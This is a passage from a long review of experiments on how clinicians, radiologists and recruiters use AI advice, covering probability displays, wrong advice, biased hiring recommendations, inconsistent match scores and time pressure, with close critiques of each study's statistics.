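The single probability probably failed because participants had to choose a specific diagnosis, and it gave only the overall chance of malignancy. A malignancy probability of 84% could mean 80% for melanoma and 2% for each of the other two malignant diagnoses, or 28% for each of the three. It doesn't help a doctor who is torn between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, since both are malignant. A doctor who had settled on a harmless mole learns that this is probably wrong, but still has to guess which of the three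 malignant diagnoses is right. Showing all seven probabilities would let doctors compare individual diagnoses and still get the 84% by adding the three malignant ones, but they can't work out the seven from the 84% alone.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same number might work well for a doctor making the yes-or-no choice of whether to take a biopsy. They did find that participants used the number sensibly when switching between benign and malignant diagnoses. Without instructions, participants treated a lesion as malignant from a probability of about 17%, rather than 50%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, that cutoff means accepting almost five false alarms to catch one cancer (0.83/0.17 = 4.9), which is reasonable because a missed melanoma can be fatal.

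A small follow-up study showed doctors the seven probabilities while they made treatment decisions. Eleven doctors judged photographs of lesions they had examined in person months earlier, without being told they had seen the patients before. With the model's help, they switched from "excise" to "monitor" in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no matching rise in malignant lesions left in place. The study had no group that reconsidered its cases without the model, so some of the change may come from judging a photograph instead of a patient.

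A number can also mislead when it does describe the chosen diagnosis. In the experiment in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants looked at X-rays for signs of joint disease and then saw the model's diagnosis with a "confidence" percentage. The software calculated this as |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability that the disease is present, so 0% means an even chance of disease. If p is 0.6, the model's diagnosis is "disease" and the screen shows 20%. A reader who takes this as a 20% chance that the diagnosis is right will reject a diagnosis to which the model assigns a 60% probability.

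### Similar images

Showing similar cases is an old idea in medical software. The review *Mind the gap* (2026) describes the hope that a radiologist facing a rare or complex condition could look up past cases with known outcomes. The software finds these cases by cosine similarity, much as a face search does.

In the skin experiment, this display took more than three times as long to use as the probabilities and did not improve accuracy. Participants enlarged few of the pictures, and they enlarged fewer as they went on.

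The layout may partly explain the result. Participants saw four images for every diagnosis, however distant the matches were, which hid the most useful information: how many of the closest matches belonged to each diagnosis. If the software had shown the ten closest images overall and eight had been melanomas, that proportion would have served as a rough probability of melanoma. Instead, participants had to compare the lesion with 28 photographs and judge the resemblance themselves, which is the skill they needed help with. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of image retrieval might do better. The study was also a poor test of the tool because it used seven common diagnoses, and the tool is meant for rare ones.

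### Experience and wrong advice

Less experienced participants gained more from the seven probabilities, although the relationship was weak (r = −0.18). Those with under a year's experience changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing the model's, compared with 15% for those with more than ten years. The most experienced gained about 13 points when they had been unsure of a photograph and nothing when they had been confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the model or not use it.

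That advice is based on 15 experts and an indirect measure of confidence. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the person gave it faster than their own average. The faster answers may have been for easy photographs, on which nobody needs help.

Participants considered more than the model's top diagnosis. When they changed their minds, they nearly always switched to the top diagnosis, and they did so more often when its probability was far above that of their own choice. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the model's top one, it was usually ranked second or third. This is how people should use a set of probabilities. But rank and probability are correlated here, as they are in a fingerprint list, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

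The researchers tested faulty advice in a further experiment with 155 participants. On some photographs that the model had diagnosed correctly, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. The median participant gained 9.5 points with normal advice and lost 6.3 with faulty advice. Every experience group did worse with faulty advice than with none.

Some loss from faulty advice was almost certain, so its size is more informative. If these medians are close to the averages, faulty advice would have to affect about 60% of cases before it cancelled out the gain from normal advice. Even below that rate, it could still harm individual patients. The experiment may also understate the danger, because a random wrong diagnosis will often look implausible, while a model's own errors tend to be conditions that resemble the correct one. Such errors can also be common.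 The same model's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on photographs that patients had taken themselves.

Wrong advice did more damage in a Swedish experiment on ear infections. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. The participants diagnosed each one as a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis. A researcher had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and a wrong one on three.

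| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (18 photographs) | 67% | 83% |
| Advice wrong (3 photographs) | 41% | 25% |
| All photographs | 64% | 75% |

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers' own count of how answers changed gives a final accuracy of 70%, not 75%. Either figure is well below the 86% participants would have reached by always following the advice.

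For the three photographs with wrong advice, the count matches the table. Participants who had been right kept their answer in 148 of 322 cases, an RSR of 0.46. Hedman and colleagues report that less experienced participants were more easily misled, but this depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of initially right answers. Accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years' experience and from 35% to 17% among students, a loss of about 20 points in both groups. The students lost half of their right answers and the experienced doctors about a third. With only three photographs, neither comparison is precise.

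### Radiologists and Bayes' rule

Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists a probability for every option did not help them, and their experiment provides the fullest explanation of why. It used CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The model gave a separate probability for each of several findings, such as a cloudy area in the lung. Radiologists then set a slider to their own probability for each finding and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

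The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model never had. Before starting, all the radiologists read about the model's performance and saw its output on 50 example patients, so unfamiliarity with the model is not an obvious explanation for their results.

When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer to the five specialists' verdict. By contrast, seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%. Radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and seeing the probabilities made them about 4% slower, or roughly seven seconds.

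To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated what each radiologist should have believed, using the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients both with and without the model. For each finding, a machine-learning program estimated how often the specialists' verdict was positive, given the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the model's probabilities. The researchers treated this estimate as the ideal answer under Bayes' rule. They compared it with what radiologists reported after seeing the model's output, and estimated the weights in the equation for combining two opinions.

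The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the model's evidence a weight of 0.26, when the ideal is 1 for each. With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*.

The researchers call ignoring the overlap between the two opinions *signal dependence neglect*. They couldn't observe it directly, so they inferred it by fitting three versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better, with a misfit score of 3, than the two in which they allow for it, which scored 32 and 29.

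A made-up case shows how this can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one and puts the probability at 20%. The model then shows 40%. Because this is far above 10%, it looks like strong evidence for the finding, enough to multiply the odds by six. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would move to 60%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist moves to 32%.

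But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the model's score. Suppose the model usually scores shadows like this well above 40% when the finding is real, so that a score of 40% is only half as likely with the finding as without it. The score is then evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should lower their estimate to 11%.

In this example, giving the model too little weight partly offsets the error from ignoring the overlap. Training that only taught radiologists to trust the model more would move their estimate from 32% towards 60%, further from the right answer.

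The researchers sorted the radiologists' unaided assessments by what ignoring the overlap would do to them. Error here is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, counted as 0 or 1, and it averaged 0.22 overall:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error when the model was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
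| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The average is flat because a large benefit in a quarter of assessments almost exactly offsets smaller harms in the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist who does. When the model's prediction was nearly certain that a finding was absent, the model did better alone than radiologists did with its help, but when the prediction was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better. If missing a disease is harmful enough, the best arrangement for cloudy areas in the lung still sends about half of the cases to a person. This reasoning treats each finding separately, but a real X-ray needs one reader for all of them.

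Results also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them did improve with the model. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Martin (2026), *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. That makes sense, since radiologists need to recognize when they are likely to be wrong to know when to defer to the model.

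It is less clear why seven probabilities helped so much with skin lesions when probabilities did nothing for X-rays. One difference is that the skin raters had to pick one diagnosis, so anyone who was persuaded switched completely, while the radiologists could move their sliders part of the way. Another is that the skin model was about 14 points more accurate than the average participant, who had only the photograph, so switching to its answer was usually right.

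Both experiments used old models, so they are better evidence about how clinicians combine probabilities than about how accurate a clinician with a current model would be. A more accurate model would give uncertain predictions less often, which should reduce the harm seen in the X-ray study. But clinicians who gave its predictions a weight of 0.26 would also lose more accuracy by doing so.

### Labels, ranked lists and reasoning

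Few recent studies change only how a diagnosis is displayed. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians a model's diagnosis of breast ultrasound images, first as a label and later with a probability for each of three options. When the top probability was below 90%, clinicians agreed with the model less and took longer than when they saw only the label. According to the abstract, high probabilities also caused over-reliance and lowered accuracy. That claim is shaky because the reported drop in accuracy was 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.02, while a drop of 8.7 points with low probabilities had a p-value of 0.675, so the two p-values may have been swapped. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

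A larger experiment tested ranked diagnoses. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model:

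| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain in accuracy over no help | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (p = 0.15) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (p = 0.45) | 63–80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 30% |

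Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, although doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. That could explain why they missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they so often chose the first item when it was wrong, since in three of those seven cases the right answer was lower on the same list.

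The list also had no probabilities, so radiologists couldn't tell whether GPT-4 ranked its first diagnosis far above the second or only slightly above it. The skin raters used this kind of gap to decide when to keep their own diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues did not test whether adding probabilities would have helped.

Their results don't establish that the format caused the differences. GPT-4 gave different answers in each format, and its first answer was wrong in seven cases with the list but only four with the reasoning. The radiologists gave no answer before seeing the output, so the last column may overstate how often GPT-4 misled them. In a regression that allowed for GPT-4's errors, the reasoning still had an advantage. But that advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

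In a study of skin diagnosis, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a prediction shown only with its confidence score against similar images, heat maps that highlight parts of the photograph, and explanations written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Digital Health Insights reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the basic prediction and by 17.7% with the written explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that written explanations help more than a prediction with a confidence score.

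Clinicians who see the same AI output tend to agree with each other more, whatever its format. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye specialists ranked their diagnoses before and after reading a response from AMIE, a diagnostic model, and agreement on the top diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. Agreement also rose among the Swedish participants. Part of the increase is welcome, because people who are right more often will also agree more often. But three-quarters of the Swedish answers were wrong when the advice was wrong, so a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should get it from a doctor who hasn't seen the model's output.

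## Hiring: match scores and recommended applicants

Scores in recruitment software are harder to check than scores for faces or for diagnoses such as melanoma, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out. No test can show whether an employer picked the right applicant, because the rejected ones never did the job. Experiments on hiring therefore have to measure something other than plain accuracy.

### What a match score measures

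A match score is supposed to show how well an applicant fits a job, but vendors calculate it in different ways. According to PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement*, its software extracts the required skills from a job description and gives each one a weight, which the recruiter can change. It then looks for evidence of those skills in the résumé and combines the results with a fixed formula. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, uses a model that reads the advertisement and the CV together and predicts a score. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) explains that the model learned from candidates' positive and negative responses to jobs that recruiters suggested.

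A high score from PageUp means the résumé mentions many of the important skills, while a high score from Jobindex means the candidate resembles people who welcomed similar suggestions. Neither score is the probability that the applicant will do the job well.

Turning a match score into a confidence score would require a definition of success. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether a score "predicts a defensible criterion", but employers can reasonably disagree about the criterion. The review describes a field experiment on AI interviews that measured job offers, job starts and short-term retention. These outcomes can be counted, but someone who stays isn't necessarily good at the job.

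Employers also see job performance only for the people they hire. If software scores 100 applicants and an employer interviews the top 20 and hires five, the employer can't tell whether any of the 80 it never interviewed would have done better than those five.

### Identical CVs with different scores

Even when there is no correct score, an unchanged application should get the same score each time. The campaign group Privacy International tested this in early 2026 for *Humanless Resources?*, using two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and two staff members applied to them repeatedly with the same CVs. Each person used a plain CV of their own and another that ChatGPT had written from their job history and the full job advertisement.

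| Platform, job and CV | Scores for identical applications |
|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer, own CV | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, own CV | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist, ChatGPT's CV | 4.57, except for one 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist, own CV | 28% for eight of ten, different for the other two |
| Manatal, technologist, ChatGPT's CV | As low as 55% and as high as 78% |

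Talenteria's scores also varied when all ten copies went to a single listing, so the variation would affect applicants competing for the same job. Ten draws from a normal curve span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the legal officer's range of 1.73 points suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56. If every applicant's score varied this much, someone whose average score was half a point below a rival's would score higher than the rival about 26% of the time. With a gap of a full point, this would happen about 10% of the time. These are rough estimates from ten scores, but they suggest that recruiters shouldn't give much weight to a gap of a few tenths of a point.

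When identical applications receive different scores, a threshold can lead to different decisions about them. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how testers set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6 and send those who scored between 6 and 9 to interview. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below 6. The platform also sorted applications inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

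Automatic rejection also means nobody reads the low-scoring CVs. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that human review must cover every candidate, not just the high scorers.

Both platforms scored ChatGPT's CVs higher than the plain ones, even though ChatGPT's left out the names of employers and universities and still contained unfilled placeholders. On Talenteria, the technologist's lowest score with ChatGPT's CV (4.4) was well above the highest score with the plain one (3.3). ChatGPT was given the advertisement and reused its language, which suggests that the scores partly measure how closely a CV repeats the advertisement. An applicant who did the same by hand might score just as well, so the results don't show that AI writing itself raises scores.

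Talenteria (2026) made the same point in its reply: a heavily tailored CV may appear more aligned with the job because it contains more matching terms. The company accepted that scores may vary somewhat but added that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, based its scoring on more specific job requirements and let recruiters override the score. Manatal did not reply.

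The comparison with human reviewers is fair. Privacy International didn't have recruiters score the same CVs, so its test can't show whether recruiters or the software are more consistent. But Talenteria's reply gives no figures for how much scores vary in the new version. To override a score, a recruiter also has to be able to judge the CV without it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) found that recruiters who used generative AI reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and concluded that the tools were eroding the skills recruiters need for meaningful oversight.

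### Ticks and crosses beside equally qualified applicants

Privacy International tested only software, but *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people follow a system's racial bias when they choose whom to interview. It analysed the choices of 528 US participants, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. The experiment covered eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

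In each round, participants saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had experience for a different job and served as an attention check. All the applicants were men. Their names and their membership of student and heritage groups signalled their race.

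The simulated AI showed a green tick beside applicants it recommended and a red cross beside the others, but no scores. Every participant did one round with no advice and then, in random order, rounds with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. In neutral rounds, the AI recommended one White and one non-White applicant. In severely biased rounds, it recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other.

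The researchers based the moderate level of bias on rates they measured in real software. They used three language models to compare thousands of versions of the résumés with the job descriptions by cosine similarity, and counted how often White applicants reached the top 10%. Some participants saw advice that favoured White applicants at those rates, and others saw the reverse.

Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant picked either two White applicants and one non-White applicant or the opposite. The table shows the estimated probability that the White applicants were in the majority:

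| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

The widely reported figure of about 90% comes from the rounds with high-status jobs and severe bias. It is the estimated share of those rounds in which participants picked both of the applicants the AI recommended, giving the favoured race a majority of the three people picked. The estimate was 90.4% when the AI recommended only White applicants and 90.7% when it recommended only non-White applicants. Picking three of the four applicants at random would produce 50%.

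When the AI recommended only White applicants, they got about 63% of the interviews, not 90%, because there were only two of them for three places. A White applicant's chance of an interview rose from about 75% to 95%, while that of a non-White applicant with an equally good résumé fell from about 75% to 55%.

The advice was easy to accept because four of the applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI's ticks to choose among them. The experiment shows that reviewers can adopt an AI's bias when applicants are similarly qualified. It doesn't show whether they would choose a clearly weaker applicant because of a tick, since the AI always rejected the unqualified one.

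Some participants were also not reading carefully. They picked the unqualified applicant in 15% of the rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds. Everyone had the same four minutes, so the results can't show whether rushing made people follow the advice.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who rated its advice as poor, severely biased advice against White applicants for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of choosing mostly White applicants by 44.6 percentage points. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily resist a bias they recognise.

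### The implicit association test

About half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when they press the same key for a racial group and for words such as "competent" or "unskilled". Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

Taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic applicants in high-status jobs by about 13 points. For Asian applicants, the main change was in low-status jobs, where the preference for them fell by a similar amount. The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant.

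The University of Washington, where most of the researchers work, summarised this as bias dropping by 13%. The 13 points are an average over choices made with all kinds of AI advice, including none, so they don't show that the test protects people against biased AI. The researchers report no significant sign that the test changed how strongly people followed the AI, and participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. Participants may simply have guessed from a test about race what the experiment was about.

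### Models that people could ignore

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, had earlier used a task with correct answers. Participants saw eight real professional biographies without names or job titles and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four worked in a similar one, such as professors when the participant was looking for teachers. This let the researchers measure accuracy as well as bias, although the task tested reading biographies rather than hiring.

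Some participants worked alone. Others saw a label beside each biography, either the name of the occupation or "Not Selected", and knew that they could ignore it. The labels came from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that uses the words in a biography without regard to their order, or from random choice. The display was otherwise identical and showed no confidence scores. Averaged over six occupations, the results were:

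| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of people who saw them | How often people repeated a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 58% | – |
| Random choice | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% |
| Bag-of-words model | 83% | 72% | 76% |

Both real models helped, but people would have done much better by copying every label the models gave. They did best with the bag-of-words model, although it was slightly less accurate than the neural network. The figures imply that they followed about 81% of its correct labels, compared with 71% for the neural network. They also followed more of its wrong labels, so they were more willing to follow it but no better at spotting its mistakes.

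Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand. Its mistakes may instead have looked more plausible. Unaided people agreed with the two models about equally often, but the researchers checked this across all biographies, not just the ones each model got wrong.

The study measured bias by comparing how often women and men who really had the occupation were selected. The bag-of-words model selected male surgeons 16 points more often than female surgeons. The gap was also 16 points for people who saw the model's labels, compared with 6 points for people working alone, which could be chance. People working alone favoured women among paralegals and teachers, but people who saw the neural network's labels showed no significant gap in any occupation.

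The researchers conclude that an unbiased neural network reduced human bias while the simpler model introduced it. Their own table weakens this conclusion, because it shows significant gaps for the neural network in three of the six occupations. There was also a significant gap of 13 points in favour of male surgeons when the labels were random and so had no real bias to pass on. The bag-of-words labels may have added to the bias against female surgeons, but much of the increase could have had another cause.

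### Ranked candidates at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex use a system that recommends candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each job, the system lists 100 candidates, and the recruiter can look through the list or go straight to a manual search. Recruiters usually contact around 20 people. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from between April 2023 and July 2025. They describe a list built from match scores, but don't mention showing the scores to recruiters.

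They measured the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men, so that 1 means equal treatment and lower values mean fewer women:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top candidates, without human selection | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
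| – those contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| – those found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Wilson and colleagues' participants largely copied the software's imbalance, but recruiters did not simply copy it. The recruiters had far more freedom, since they could choose from 100 recommended people and then search for others. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender in the search results, so recruiters had less personal information to react to.

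Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the list first led to fairer choices than manual searching alone. The data don't establish this, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed. The mix of jobs could explain much of the difference. In jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the software's own top candidates scored 0.71. The average over all jobs was 0.70, which puts the jobs where they skipped it at about 0.68. So a gap of roughly 0.03 existed before any recruiter made a choice, compared with 0.04 in the people they contacted. (The researchers give the second gap as 0.063, but that is the difference for candidates found by searching afterwards.)

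The study also can't show whether recruiters chose better people, because Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove unfair treatment either, because the comparison covers everyone in the database, and fewer women than men may have the background for a particular job.

### Advice about the ideal collaborator

Software can also advise people on which qualities to look for and let them choose the person. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 397 people in the UK. Participants described their ideal partner for two tasks by weighting four traits: trustworthiness, competence, sociability and attractiveness. The tasks were a money game that depended on trust and a set of reasoning problems. Participants could change their weights after seeing an AI's advice.

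One group saw recommended weights, a second saw the weights with an explanation, and a third saw only information about which traits matter for the task (a "knowledge nudge"). For the reasoning task, the researchers counted 27% of the first group, 33% of the second and 44% of the third as relying on the AI, a significant trend (p = 0.004). For the trust game, the figures were 29%, 30% and about a third, with no detectable trend (p = 0.40).

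These figures probably understate the influence of the recommended weights. The researchers counted participants as relying on the AI only if their final weights had a cosine similarity above 0.978 with the advice. If the AI recommends 50, 30, 10 and 10, a participant who starts with 25 for each trait and moves halfway to the advice ends at 37.5, 27.5, 17.5 and 17.5. The weight of advice is 0.5, but the cosine similarity is only 0.965, so this participant would be counted as not relying on the AI.

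The knowledge nudge contained no numbers, so the researchers judged reliance in that group by whether the order of the traits matched. This different test could explain some of the group's higher figure. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that information without numbers persuades people more than recommended weights do.

Participants who thought the AI was intelligent relied on it more in both tasks. In the trust game, those who thought it was socially capable relied on it less, perhaps because its advice seemed too much like another person's opinion. The AI never scored or recommended an actual person, so the results may not apply to choosing between applicants.

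### Numbers beside applicants

*How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on scores. In the experiment, 600 people acted as hiring managers, and each evaluated a male or female candidate for chief electrical engineer. They saw a high AI rating, a low one or none. High ratings made people judge the candidate as more competent and likeable, and low ratings did the opposite. High ratings helped men more than women, so a system that gave a man and a woman the same high rating could still give the man an advantage.

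But participants rated one person rather than choosing among several. In the experiment with three robbery candidates, random scores raised people's ratings of resemblance but did not detectably change whom they picked. Higher ratings may likewise not lead to more job offers, especially if rival applicants also have high scores.

In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), all recruiters had a résumé score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a report from an AI interview. The hiring managers who later interviewed the candidates did not see the report or know which group a candidate came from, so their judgement provides a separate check on the recruiters' choices. This design isolates the value of the report. A similar field experiment could isolate the value of the résumé score by hiding it from a random half of the recruiters.

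It is also unclear whether numbers would pass on more or less bias than ticks. Suppose four applicants score 7.2, 7.1, 7.0 and 6.9, and the software recommends the top two. Ticks and crosses make the second and third applicants look very different, even though their scores are almost tied. A recruiter who sees the scores and knows that they vary could ignore the gap, but one who takes the decimals seriously might treat it as a real difference in ability.

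Wilson and colleagues note that their experiment did not test scores. Repeating it with scores, and varying the score gap between equally qualified applicants, would show whether people discount small differences. A version in which the clearly better applicant has the lower score would show how large the gap has to be before people choose the wrong person.

Designers could also show the uncertainty directly. The prototype in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) lets recruiters switch from an ordinary ranking to one based on each candidate's expected rank, with a second table of candidates whose position is especially uncertain. Recruiters can choose how many of these uncertain candidates to see. This could help them find candidates whom an unlucky score would have hidden, but only if they spend time on the second table.

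## Choosing with AI advice under time pressure

A recruiter with hundreds of applications to review may never open a second table of uncertain candidates, however useful it is. Fingerprint examiners, border officers and pathologists also work under time pressure. Most of the experiments described so far didn't vary how much time participants had, so they can't show how haste changes the way people use a display.

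### Chosen time, slow displays and deadlines

Quick comparisons were associated with more missed matches in two of the fingerprint experiments, but quick answers were more often right in the face searches that Heyer and colleagues tested. People chose their own pace in both cases, so neither result shows how hurrying affects accuracy.

In the experiment with the made-up bone disease, Johnson also looked at how long people chose to spend on their diagnoses. The higher-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group but repeated more of the model's mistakes. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time was associated with 3.09 times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. Johnson writes that people with more at stake deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the reported effects don't quite support this. Multiplying them (3.09 × 0.32) gives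 an odds ratio of 0.99 for the higher-stakes group, so extra time there went with neither more nor less resistance to wrong advice.

Reading AI advice also takes time. In the skin experiment, the similar images took 16.5 seconds on average, so a doctor with ten seconds per photograph could use the seven probabilities but not the images, even if both were equally informative.

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to impose it on some people or cases and not on others. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues can't show this effect because every participant had the same four-minute limit.

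### Medicines for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and rules for working out which medicines would treat them. The best medicine, which used the most symptoms, scored 1 point, a second-best medicine scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

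The AI recommended one medicine and gave a short reason, but no score. It chose the best medicine for 60% of aliens, the second-best for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, so a participant who always followed it would average 0.70. Some participants saw the recommendation with the question. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. For a third group, each question was randomly assigned one of these two arrangements or no help. A smaller group never had help.

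Participants under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue. Those who gave an answer first then had a suggested 20 seconds to reconsider it.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks or without them:

| AI help | Average score, without clocks → with clocks | Seconds per alien | Share of wrong or second-best recommendations copied |
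|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the question | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without the clocks, the three kinds of help did not differ detectably in score, speed or copying. With the clocks, people who saw the recommendation immediately were faster than the other two groups (p = 0.02 for both) and copied more bad recommendations (p = 0.04 for both). The rise from 41% to 59% was also statistically significant (p = 0.008).

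Swaroop and colleagues call this copying "over-reliance", but people who saw the recommendation immediately did not first give an answer of their own, so the count includes mistakes they would have made without it. The drop from 0.66 to 0.51 among unaided participants suggests that people make more of these mistakes when hurried.

The extra copying lowered scores only slightly. Bad recommendations made up 40% of the total, and half of them still earned 0.5. An 18-point rise in copying would therefore lower the average score by about 0.05 if it were spread evenly across good and bad recommendations and people would otherwise have chosen the best medicine. The actual drop was 0.03.

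Whether to show the recommendation at once depends on how much harm a mistake does. At the speeds in the table, a hurried person treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes when the recommendation is shown at once, and 22 when it is shown after a first answer. The roughly seven extra aliens add about 5.1 points gained and 2.4 points lost. Showing the recommendation at once is therefore better if the harm of losing a point is less than about twice the benefit of gaining one. That may be true for sorting routine applications, but probably not for choosing a suspect.

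The same reasoning shows that speed is a poor goal by itself. Someone who spent five seconds copying each recommendation would treat 240 aliens and collect 168 points, far more than anyone who read the rules, but would give 48 aliens a wrong medicine and another 48 the second-best.

An earlier experiment gave 159 people a clock in some five-minute blocks but not others. Copying rose only from 51% to 56% when people saw the recommendation immediately, which could be chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it was removed, so their later untimed blocks looked much like the timed ones. An experiment that hurries the same people only some of the time may therefore underestimate the effect of pressure. Staff who learn shortcuts in a busy week might also keep using them in a quiet one.

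### People who over-relied and people who didn't

Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who had AI help into two equal groups by how often they copied bad recommendations. This tendency was fairly stable, and a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, both with and without the clocks (p < 0.0001 for each).

People who copied the AI less scored higher than both the AI alone and the unaided participants, a result called complementarity. Under time pressure, those who copied it more scored higher than the unaided participants but not the AI.

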